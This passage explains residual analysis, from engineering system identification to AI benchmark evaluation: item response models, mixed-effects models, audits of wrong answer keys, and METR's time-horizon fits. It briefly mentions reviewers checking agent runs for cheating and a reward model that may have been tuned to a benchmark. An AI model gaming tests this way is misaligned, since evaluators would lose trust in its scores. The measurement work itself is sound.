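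Carefully chosen input frequencies also reveal nonlinearity. Squaring a sine wave of frequency 1 produces a constant and a wave of frequency 2, while cubing it produces waves of frequencies 1 and 3. If the input contains only frequencies 1, 3 and 7, a linear system can respond only at those frequencies. Any output at even frequencies, beyond the noise, comes from effects such as squaring. Output at frequency 5 comes from effects such as cubing, for example through the sum 1 + 1 + 3.

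Before choosing a model, Schoukens and Ljung measured the noise and the nonlinear part of the output in an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The nonlinear part was about 10% of the output with small inputs and dominated it with large ones. In both cases it was over a hundred times larger than the noise. A linear model is therefore good enough for someone who will apply only small inputs and can accept errors of 10%. For large inputs, a nonlinear model could reduce the error by a factor of up to 100.

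The same method can show how much a useful model leaves out. In one experiment, researchers moved volunteers' wrists with seven periodic signals, each repeated 210 times, and recorded the electrical activity of the brain. A linear model could explain only about 10% of the variation in the recordings, while squaring-type effects accounted for over 70%. A model with squared terms explained 46% of the variation in new data. Noise made up about 10%, which left about 44% unexplained. Schoukens and Ljung still consider the model useful for understanding how the brain responds to the movement, because that purpose tolerates errors that would be unacceptable in a controller.

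### When the system is nonlinear

A linear model of a nonlinear system can pass both standard residual tests, which check whether the residual is correlated with the input or with its own past. For example, a system might cube its input, y = u³, and receive independent random inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear model is then y = 3u. Its residual, u³ − 3u, has neither correlation, so the model passes both tests, although its fit is only 37%. If the input variance is 4, the best linear model becomes y = 12u. More data would give a more precise estimate of either slope, but each slope describes the system only under the kind of input used to estimate it.

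Ljung (2001), in *Estimating Linear Time-Invariant Models of Nonlinear Time-Varying Systems*, shows that for almost any system there is a linear one with the same correlations within and between the input and the output. Standard linear methods use only these correlations, so they can always deliver an unfalsified linear model, with an uncertainty that shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But the equivalent linear system depends on the input, so a model obtained for one input may be useless for another.

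One simulated system was a long, thin rotating body. The input was a twisting force along an axis 0.1 radians away from one of the body's natural axes of rotation, and the output was the speed of rotation around that natural axis. A third-order linear model fitted to 10,000 data points passed the residual tests and explained 99.97% of the output variation one step ahead, but only 0.13% in simulation. When the angle was 0.003 radians and the system nearly linear, the simulation figure was 99.39%. In the linear analysis, the failure was attributed to noise, so an engineer who knew that the measurements contained almost none would have had reason to doubt the model.

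A nonlinear model can also fail on inputs within the tested range of amplitudes and frequencies, as Schoukens and Ljung show on the spring circuit. They fitted a nonlinear model to the response to a random signal, then tested it on more of the same signal and on a sine wave that swept slowly through the frequencies. Both test signals had nearly the same maximum amplitude and the same distribution of power over frequencies. The errors were much larger on the sweep, because near its resonance the circuit built up far larger movements than the random signal had caused, which took its internal state outside the tested range. Covering the amplitudes and frequencies of interest is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Engineers can also plot the internal states that each signal reaches and check whether the test data cover them.

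The circuit also provides evidence for Occam's razor. When Schoukens and Ljung reduced the number of nonlinear parameters from 30 to 3, the error on data like the original test signal fell from 0.49% to 0.40%, and the error on a signal that reached twice the amplitude fell substantially. The reduced model had the same structure as the physical circuit, which probably explains why it extrapolated so well. They warn that this is not guaranteed, since the simplest model that fits need not match the physics and different structures can produce identical outputs.

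Extrapolation can also fail abruptly. A nonlinear model of a lithium-ion battery often became unstable on validation data because its polynomial terms grew rapidly outside the states covered by the test. The engineers had chosen the model's domain after measuring how nonlinear the battery was. At 25 °C, the nonlinear part of the battery's response was under 1% of the output at 90% charge and about 10% at 10% charge. A later version of the model covers temperatures from 5 to 40 °C and charge levels from 2% to 10%. A linear model is enough for higher charge levels.

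Structural errors also distort the uncertainty that the software reports. In a wind tunnel test of a wing, Schoukens and Ljung found that the spread of a linear model over eight repetitions, each with a different random signal, was about three times the calculated standard deviation. The usual formula assumes that the errors are independent of the input, but structural errors depend on it. Schoukens and Ljung see no reliable theoretical replacement and advise engineers to repeat the experiment with varied inputs and report the spread.

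### Forecasts and responses in heated houses

In *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control* (October 2026), Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues tested pretrained forecasters for controlling a heat pump. These forecasters are neural networks that continue a new series of measurements without training on it. The controller compares many plans for the temperature of the water the pump supplies by forecasting the room temperature under each, then picks the best. It therefore needs forecasts for plans that nobody has carried out.

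The tests covered 240 cases from simulated houses. In each case the forecaster received between 1 and 21 days of history, the weather forecast and a plan for the next 24 hours. Each case had seven plans: the one the ordinary controller would have used (the nominal plan), four that shifted it up or down by 2 or 6 °C, and two that varied it irregularly. The simulator calculated the room temperature each plan would have produced.

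This gave two separate measures. The nominal error is the average absolute error of the forecast under the nominal plan. The response gain compares how the forecasts and the true temperatures change from plan to plan. For each time step, one subtracts the average over all plans, separately for the forecasts and for the true values, and then calculates

gain = Σ (forecast deviation × true deviation) / Σ (true deviation)²

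Suppose three plans lead to true temperatures of 20, 21 and 22 °C, and the forecasts are 20.9, 21.1 and 21.3 °C. The true deviations are −1, 0 and 1, and the forecast deviations are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the gain is 0.4/2 = 0.2. A gain of 1 means a response of the right size, and 0 means no response in the right direction. If the middle plan is the nominal one, the nominal error is only 0.1 °C, but the forecasts capture only a fifth of the effect of changing the plan.

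When the history came from the ordinary controller, making it longer reduced the nominal error but did not improve the gain. That controller sets the water temperature in response to the state of the house, so the effect of the water is hard to separate from everything else. Amria and colleagues then used histories in which the water temperature followed random steps with an amplitude of 1.5, 6 or 24 °C. The gain rose with both the amplitude and the length of the history, and came close to 1 with the largest steps and 21 days of history. The nominal error also rose with the amplitude, so the history with the lowest nominal error was the least informative about the effect of the controls.

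A simple linear model fitted to each history had the highest gain in most conditions, though it could not be fitted reliably to short histories. Its structure was probably close to that of the simulated houses, which favours it. Training one pretrained forecaster, Chronos-2, further on data from 131 other houses helped most when the history was short. Even after this training, Chronos-2's gain stayed well below 1 when the history contained no deliberate variation.

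It is still unclear how response gain relates to good control. In a preliminary trial, Amria and colleagues let the forecasters control 17 simulated houses for two days each. With a two-day history, Chronos-2 did better than the linear model on a combined measure of energy use and comfort, even when the history had no deliberate variation at the start. They suspect that the new controller's own actions supplied the missing variation, but did not test this. A forecaster with a gain of 1 can also make other errors. The one real house in the study ran only under its own controller, so forecasts for other plans could not be checked against measured responses.

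### What an identification report contains

Engineers have no single required format, but the practices above imply what a careful report should include. The table shows invented entries for a model of the water heater.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and acceptable error | Forecast water temperature an hour ahead, within 1 °C |
| System and date | Two-litre heater, tested on 4 March |
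| Inputs | 40 to 60 volts, in steps of 2 to 20 minutes |
| States reached | Water at 20 to 30 °C, room at 18 to 21 °C |
| Noise level and its source | 0.1 °C, from three repeats of one voltage sequence |
| Model structure | Linear in squared voltage; a version linear in voltage failed |
| Fit on new data | 92% in simulation, 96% one step ahead |
| Residual tests | Independence: pass to lag 25. Whiteness: fail at lags 1 to 4, probably draughts |
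| Error model | Below 3% of the response for changes slower than 2 minutes |
| Uncertainty | Spread over five experiments with different voltage sequences |
| Validity domain | The voltages, temperatures and step lengths above |
| Disclaimer | No evidence for faster changes, other rooms or water near boiling |

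## Residual checks on benchmark scores

A plain average is a fitted model with one parameter, the success rate it predicts for every item. Anyone with the item-level results can therefore check its residuals for patterns.

### Short and long inputs

Suppose an AI system gets 700 of 1,000 items right, so the evaluators report 70%. Half of the items have short inputs and half have long ones. The system gets 450 of the short ones right (90%) and 250 of the long ones (50%).

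Each right answer has a residual of 0.30 and each wrong answer −0.70. On the short items, the residuals add up to 450 × 0.30 − 50 × 0.70 = 100, an average of 0.20, or 20 percentage points. On the long items, the average is −0.20. If the success rate were 70% on every item, the standard error of a score on 500 items would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. Each group's score is therefore nearly ten standard errors from the prediction.

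If a benchmark has equal numbers of short and long inputs, a system that gets 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones right scores 70%. For a buyer whose inputs are long nine times out of ten, the system's expected score is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%. A second system that got 70% of both groups right would have the same benchmark score, but this buyer could still expect 70% from it. The 54% has a limited validity domain, because it assumes that the buyer's long inputs resemble the benchmark's.

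Evaluators can replace the average with a fitted two-parameter model, which predicts 90% accuracy on short inputs and 50% on long ones, and check the new residuals. Suppose 100 of the items are about law and the system got 57 of them right. Against the plain average of 70%, the residual is −13 points, nearly three standard errors, and law looks like a weak subject. But if 80 of the law items have long inputs, the two-parameter model predicts 58%, and the residual shrinks to −1 point, so the apparent weakness in law was due to the long inputs.

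### Item response models

A split by length helps only if someone thinks to check length. Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, estimate each item's difficulty from the results of many test-takers, so no one has to guess what makes an item hard. These results form a response matrix, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, describes as a table with one row per AI system and one column per item.

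The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(system *m* gets item *i* right) = σ(θ_m − b_i), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Here θ_m is the ability of the system and b_i is the difficulty of the item. A system with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. The two-parameter version multiplies the difference by a discrimination a_i, which sets how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, the same chances become 88% and 12%. The four-parameter version adds a floor c_i, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d_i, for slips that even the strongest systems make:

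P = c_i + (d_i − c_i) × σ(a_i (θ_m − b_i))

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, fits a logistic curve of the same family but uses the time a task takes people instead of an estimated difficulty.

Item response models also help when systems have taken different tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, Stanford AIMS Lab counts 72 systems and 1,055 problems, but 11% of the system-problem pairs have no result because evaluators tested the older systems on earlier, smaller sets. Plain averages then compare scores on different problems, while an item response model can allow for the difficulty of the problems each system faced. But the model assumes that an item's difficulty is the same for every system. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that interactive tests may break this assumption, because the difficulty of a later step can depend on what the system did earlier.

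### Mixed-effects models and two meanings of accuracy

A mixed-effects model treats the item difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they spread. For a right-or-wrong score, a simple version is

log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = μ + β × L_i + u_i

where p_i is the chance of success on item *i*, μ sets the overall level, L_i is 1 for a long input and 0 for a short one, and β is the effect of length. The term u_i is the item's own deviation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. The name comes from the mixture of fixed effects, such as β, and random effects, such as u_i.

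Random effects can also apply to groups of items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, with each point in a review as an item. About a quarter of the variance on the log-odds scale of the formula above was between the reviewed papers. Points about the same paper therefore tended to succeed or fail together, and an analysis that treated them as independent would have overstated its precision.

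*New Report*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its publication AI 800-3 (February 2026), distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. In an invented example, system X always answers 100 of 200 questions correctly and always fails the rest, while system Y has a 50% chance on every question. Both average 50%. For one run, the usual formula (the standard deviation of the results divided by √200) gives a standard error of 3.5 points. This is too large for X's benchmark accuracy, since another run on the same questions would give exactly 50% again. It is correct for X's generalized accuracy, because X might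 be able to answer more or fewer of 200 new questions. Averaging ten runs on the same questions leaves the standard error of generalized accuracy unchanged for X but reduces it to 1.1 points for Y.

NIST tested 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. It found that the usual intervals were too wide for benchmark accuracy, and that they were valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary. Mixed-effects models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, provided their assumptions held. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

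The fitted models also showed differences that don't appear in average scores. A group of systems averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their results on each question were more consistent from run to run, but their success varied more between questions. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 systems, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty.

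Mixed-effects models require more assumptions about the data than averages do. NIST replies that these models also offer some ways to check their assumptions, and that the checks can expose problems in a benchmark's design. In the example with short and long inputs, however, even a well-checked estimate of generalized accuracy would be about 70%, because the similar questions it covers would be half short and half long.

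What a mixed-effects model calls residual variance also needs care. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) describes a fitted model of how favourably AI systems write about brands:

score = μ + brand + language + provider + prompt + residual

This formula has no term for one provider's system being unusually negative in one language, so any such effect goes into the residual. The paper therefore warns against describing the residual as pure noise between repeated runs.

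### Translating the engineering tests

The counterpart of the independence test in AI evaluation is to compare the average residual across features of the items and the test.

| Feature | What a pattern can mean |
|---|---|
| Topic | Weak knowledge of a subject, or wrong answer keys in it |
| Input length | The system misses information in long inputs |
| Language | Weaker ability in that language, or poor translation of the items |
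| Task family | Items built from one template succeed or fail together |
| Grader | One grader is stricter than another on some answers |
| Repeated run | Settings or software changed between runs |

The choice of grader can strongly affect scores. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), AI systems from seven providers scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. Averaging over more texts does not remove grader effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repeated runs reduces the errors each of these introduces, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only if evaluators try several options.

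Raw residuals are hard to compare because their expected size depends on the predicted chance of success. Dividing by the standard deviation solves this:

z = (y − p) / √(p(1 − p))

The standardized residual of an answer is z = (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)), where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the fitted model's predicted chance of a right answer. A wrong answer has a z of −3 if p is 0.9 and −1 if p is 0.5. If the fitted model is correct, z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Analysts often average z² for each item or grader, which gives a measure called outfit. Outfit should be near 1, and values well above 1 mean that the results are more erratic than the fitted model predicts. A related measure, infit, gives less weight to surprises on very easy or very hard items.

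The whiteness test needs residuals that are ordered in time. For benchmark scores, analysts can instead check whether the residuals on one item are correlated with those on another. Item response models assume local independence, which *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) explains as the requirement that a student's answers to two items be related only through the student's ability. To test this, the analyst calculates the correlation between all test-takers' residuals on one item and their residuals on the other. This correlation is called Q3, after the psychometrician Wendy Yen's 1984 paper. If two items use the same diagram, anyone who misreads it fails both, and Q3 is positive.

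Even when items are independent, Q3 averages slightly below zero, because the analyst estimates each ability from the same answers. With *k* items, the expected value is about −1/(k − 1). In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), the averages for two seven-item questionnaires, one about PCs and one about mobile devices, were −0.163 and −0.164, close to the expected −1/6. Analysts therefore often subtract the average and flag item pairs whose adjusted Q3 is above 0.2. No pair in the two questionnaires exceeded 0.2 before the adjustment, but two PC pairs did afterwards, at 0.22 and 0.21.

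A fixed threshold doesn't account for the number of test-takers. With 100 test-takers, about 2% of independent pairs have a correlation above 0.2 by chance. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies Q3 to the criteria of a grading rubric, sets the threshold by simulation. The researchers generated artificial data that satisfied local independence exactly, ran the same analysis on it, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the artificial pairs exceeded.

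The average Q3 is close to zero on standard benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports 0.004 for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and 0.002 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. About 1% of item pairs in HellaSwag and 0.2% in GSM8K had an adjusted Q3 above 0.2, probably because some items share a template or topic. These results support local independence for most pairs, but a benchmark of 1,000 items has about 500,000 pairs, so 1% is about 5,000 pairs.

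### Wrong answer keys

Residuals can expose faults in the test as well as in the system. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 AI systems to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger systems matched the official answer less often than weaker ones. They fitted the four-parameter model to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that a very strong system always matches the official answer, and once with it fixed at 0, so that it never does. They flagged the items that the second version fit better.

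This flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read each item along with other systems' arguments for and against the official answer. It judged the answer key to be wrong or subjective for 81% of the flagged items, compared with 3% of the others. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had a wrong key. In one, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. GPT-5.4 might share the biases of the systems it was judging, although removing it from the 114 systems barely changed the ranking of suspicious items.

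Land and Bikel also tested the model itself by fitting it to a random 90% of the results and predicting the other 10%. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident errors.

| Prediction for a hidden result | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One success rate for everything | 0.427 |
| A separate success rate for each item | 0.339 |
| Item response model | 0.271 |

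The item response model was clearly the best, and its predicted chances closely matched the observed frequencies. But the overall figure alone would not have shown that the fit was uneven across the 32 parts of the benchmarks and worst in the parts with the most flagged answer keys (rank correlation 0.75).

The residuals also revealed an unusual reward model, a type of AI system trained to score answers. It agreed with the flagged answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

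A flagged item is only a candidate for review. Six of the flagged items came from GPQA, whose answers two independent experts had checked, and Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms. In these cases weaker systems seemed to guess while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. The method also needs results from many systems. With 57 systems, 97% of the 100 most suspicious items were still wrong, but with seven systems only 71% were.

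In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar reversals without assuming a particular curve. They ranked six systems by overall score on a benchmark, collected 20 answers from each system to every item, and flagged items whose success rate fell by more than chance would explain as overall score rose. With a 5% false-alarm rate per item, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA items, depending on the six systems used, but only 4% to 8% of items in MATH, a set of competition problems. Chance could therefore explain most of the MATH flags but not most of the GPQA flags.

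The large share of flagged items in GPQA means that these systems do not line up on a single scale of ability on its questions, so one score is a poor guide to which ones a system will get right. It does not mean that half of the answer keys are wrong. The share also depends on the systems tested. For GSM8K, it was 3.8% with one family of systems and 28.1% with a mixture from different developers.

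### Residual error behind a leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available AI systems. They used item-level results for more than 4,000 entries on six benchmarks and compared six accounts of how the abilities behind the scores relate. In the account they preferred, each item depends on a general ability and on one ability specific to its benchmark:

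P(right) = σ(a_0 g + a_k s_k − b)

Here g is the entry's general ability, s_k is its specific ability on benchmark *k*, a_0 and a_k are the item's discriminations, and b is its difficulty. Hardy and colleagues repeated the fits on 400 random samples of items and recorded which pairs of items remained related. Links between items persisted under all six fitted models, so some behaviour that the systems shared was affecting the scores without being part of any ability in those models. A habit of formatting answers in a certain way could produce such a link.

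They also shuffled the items, so the fitted models treated questions from different benchmarks as if they belonged together. The more flexible models still fitted well. Similarly, an engineer's model can pass residual tests because it has too many parameters. A good fit therefore does not prove that a benchmark measures a separate ability.

A separate mixed-effects analysis divided the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43%, since some are harder than others. Differences between submitters accounted for 8.6%, about twice the share of system architecture (4.2%). Another 15% was residual, and most of the rest came from interactions between factors, such as particular submitters doing better on particular benchmarks.

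Ranking the entries by estimated general ability instead of the published score left the overall order similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the roughly 43 systems in the top 1% of the published ranking remained in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are sensitive to noise in the leaderboard. Their ranking is not neutral either, because it leaves out abilities specific to one benchmark, which some users may want. Models of this form are also known to overstate the general ability when fitted to human data, and nobody has established whether they do so for AI systems.

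### What AI graders find hard

AI systems often grade the output of other AI systems, and developers usually check them by comparing their scores with human ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* reports a check of residuals for 17 AI graders. They and eight human graders rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted the same extended Rasch model separately to the human and the AI ratings:

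log[P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c)] = quality of the summary − strictness of the grader − severity of the criterion − threshold for c

A summary's residual hardness on a criterion is its average absolute residual. A high value means that the ratings are far from the predictions even after allowing for a poor summary, a strict grader and a demanding criterion.

Both fits were acceptable by the overall checks. The standardized residuals averaged about 0, with a standard deviation of 1.02 for the human graders and 1.03 for the AI graders. The two groups agreed moderately on the estimated quality of the summaries (correlation 0.37) and much less on residual hardness (0.15).

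The disagreement was concentrated in two criteria. The researchers called a case hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median.

| Criterion | Hard for human graders | Hard for AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The pattern held when the researchers kept only the three expert human graders and the seven largest AI systems. Agreement on quality rose to a rank correlation of 0.69, while agreement on hardness stayed at 0.09. A developer who looked only at agreement on quality could therefore trust the AI graders too much on individual cases, especially when the graders check whether a summary is faithful to its source.

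Residual hardness reflects a mix of causes, including ordinary disagreement between graders and mistakes in the fitted model. The AI graders were all fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones might behave differently.

### Switching systems in mid-conversation

Services sometimes switch AI systems mid-conversation, for example when one provider fails. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested this with nine AI systems. One system wrote all the earlier replies, and another wrote the last one. They ran every combination on 200 conversations each from the benchmarks CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, and Multi-IF, which adds new instructions at every turn. They compared each result with the second system's score when it wrote every reply.

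The effects ranged from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 13 on Multi-IF. Khraishi and colleagues fitted a simple additive model to them:

effect of switching from A to B = μ + α_A + β_B + residual

The term α_A is the average influence of the system that starts the conversation, and β_B is the average sensitivity of the system that finishes it. The fitted model explained 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The residual is the interaction specific to each pair, and Khraishi and colleagues suggest using it to decide which pairs to test further.

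For example, the additive model, applied to their published effects, predicts a gain of 10.4 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash hands over to GPT-5-nano on Multi-IF, but the measured gain was 6.1. The residual of −4.3 is the largest in that table, which makes this a pair to test again. The standard error of a single measured effect is about 3 points for this pair, so 200 conversations are too few to tell whether the two systems really work together less well than the model predicts.

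### When every fitted model fails

A common objection to residual tests is that, with enough runs, they reject every simple formula. No such formula describes an AI system exactly, so even a trivial error eventually becomes statistically significant. On this view, whether a test rejects a formula depends only on how much data the evaluators collected.

A residual check on a large benchmark can reject the plain average because of a misfit too small to matter, so a report should also give the misfit's size and location. Suppose a system's true success rates are 70.5% on short inputs and 69.5% on long ones. With 500 items of each kind, the gap is far too small to detect. With 105,000 of each, it would typically be five standard errors, and the test would firmly reject the plain average. But the expected score for a buyer with mostly long inputs would still be within half a point of that average.

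| True success rates | Items of each kind | Verdict on the plain average | Residual on long inputs | Score if nine in ten inputs are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 500 | Rejected | −20 points | 54% |
| 70.5% and 69.5% | 105,000 | Rejected | −0.5 points | 69.6% |

The usual limits for acceptable fit come from simulations with 200 to 500 test-takers and fewer than 30 items. Hardy and colleagues had about 4,000 AI systems, and with that many, a tiny residual can push a fitted model over those limits. For each pair of items, they therefore calculated both a test statistic, which grows with the number of systems, and an estimate of the leftover correlation, which does not. A positive estimate means the fitted model understates the link between the two items, and a negative one means the model overstates it.

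Whether a residual is large enough to matter depends on what the score is used for. One way to judge this is to remove the suspect items and see whether the conclusion changes. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, the researchers removed one item from each of the two flagged PC pairs and refitted their model. The results on fit and on how well the items suited the respondents stayed the same, so the dependence between the paired items, though real, was harmless for that use. Engineers likewise keep using a falsified model within a range where its errors are tolerable.

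Averaging can also make a serious misfit look small. A residual of −20 points on 5% of the items changes the average by only one point, but the full 20-point error applies to a user whose work consists entirely of such items. Evaluators therefore need to report the residual and the number of items for each group, and to state before they see the results how large an error they would accept.

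## METR's time horizons as a worked case

METR's 50% time horizon is among the most widely quoted AI metrics. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon comes from a fitted model, which has residuals and a validity domain. METR publishes the task-level results behind it, so outsiders can check the residuals.

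### From runs to hours

METR explains its method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates. Time Horizon 1.1, the version that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They belong to 79 families of similar tasks. The method has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours.
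2. Where too few people succeed, an expert estimates the time. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, this applies to 29% of the tasks.
3. The AI system attempts each task, usually six to eight times. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.

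Alexander Barry gives the formulas in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 research note for METR:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time of the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in an item response model. The fit estimates h and β separately for each AI system. An equivalent formula is that the odds of success are (h/t)^β, so the odds are even when t equals h. The horizon for any success rate p follows from this:

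p horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

50% horizon = h

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon h is 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours when β is 1 and 30 minutes when β is 0.5, because a lower β makes the curve flatter.

METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the families, the tasks within them and the runs.

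The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### Failures on easy tasks

For very short tasks, a logistic curve predicts almost certain success. AI systems occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures produce very large residuals. When the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the run fails, the standardized residual is about −32.

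METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the h and β that minimize the sum of −ln(q) over the runs, where q is the predicted probability of the result that occurred. A failure adds 0.69 to the sum if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. If an AI system passes 90% of the runs on tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, those runs add an average of 0.69 each, the same as if the curve had predicted 50% for all of them. The best way to reduce this average is to flatten the whole curve, because β sets the slope for short and long tasks alike.

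Barry measured the effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He changed its results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, then refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The horizons before and after the change imply slopes β of about 0.6 and 0.95, which give these predictions:

| Human time of the task | Success predicted from the real results | Success predicted after the change |
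|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve can be steeper. The predicted success rate rises for tasks shorter than about 5.5 hours and falls for longer ones, so the curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The results on long tasks haven't changed, but they constrain that end of the curve only weakly because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours.

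The strictly better results therefore produced a shorter 50% horizon. Barry saw a substantial reduction only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the longest at the time and so the closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had a similar effect. Its fitting program had included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%.

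### Repeated runs that agree too often

The basic curve treats repeated runs of one task as independent, with a chance of success that depends only on how long the task takes people. If that chance is 50%, six runs should all have the same result only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. But METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

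Nguyen and Fithian checked how often repeated runs agreed across 26 AI systems. Even independent runs would often agree, because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given system. Under the fitted curves, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

The time a task takes humans therefore doesn't capture everything that affects whether a particular AI system can do it. This matters to anyone who plans to retry failed tasks. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. But an AI system that always fails a third of the tasks can't complete more than two thirds of them, however many attempts it makes.

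Repeated runs on the same task also give less information than the same number of independent runs. In one version that Barry tried, runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.1, which makes eight runs worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 4.7, independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the correlation from the data instead, and point out that falsely assuming independence does not by itself make the fitted curves wrong. METR's confidence intervals allow for some of this dependence, because the resampling draws whole families and tasks before it draws runs.

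### Human time and difficulty

METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. They used the same spline for all 26 AI systems and allowed it only to rise. Barry had earlier tried a separate spline for each system and found no improvement, probably because there was too little data per system.

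Nguyen and Fithian also fitted an item response model in which every task has its own difficulty:

difficulty of a task = f(human time) + deviation of its family + deviation of the task

The function f is again a shared spline, nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes people 20 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 3 minutes. So moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's plot.

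To test the fitted models on new data, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions using four rules and three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 measures in all. Two of the rules score the horizons directly. For an 80% horizon, a failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. They compared the models with a baseline that gives all AI systems the same slope. This baseline beat METR's published version on 11 of the 12 measures.

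Both spline models had better average scores than the baseline on all 12. Much of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The three curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the early part of the trend more than the estimates for recent systems.

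Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the estimated abilities without converting them to human time. Once rescaled to METR's axis, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), a closer match than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons gave.

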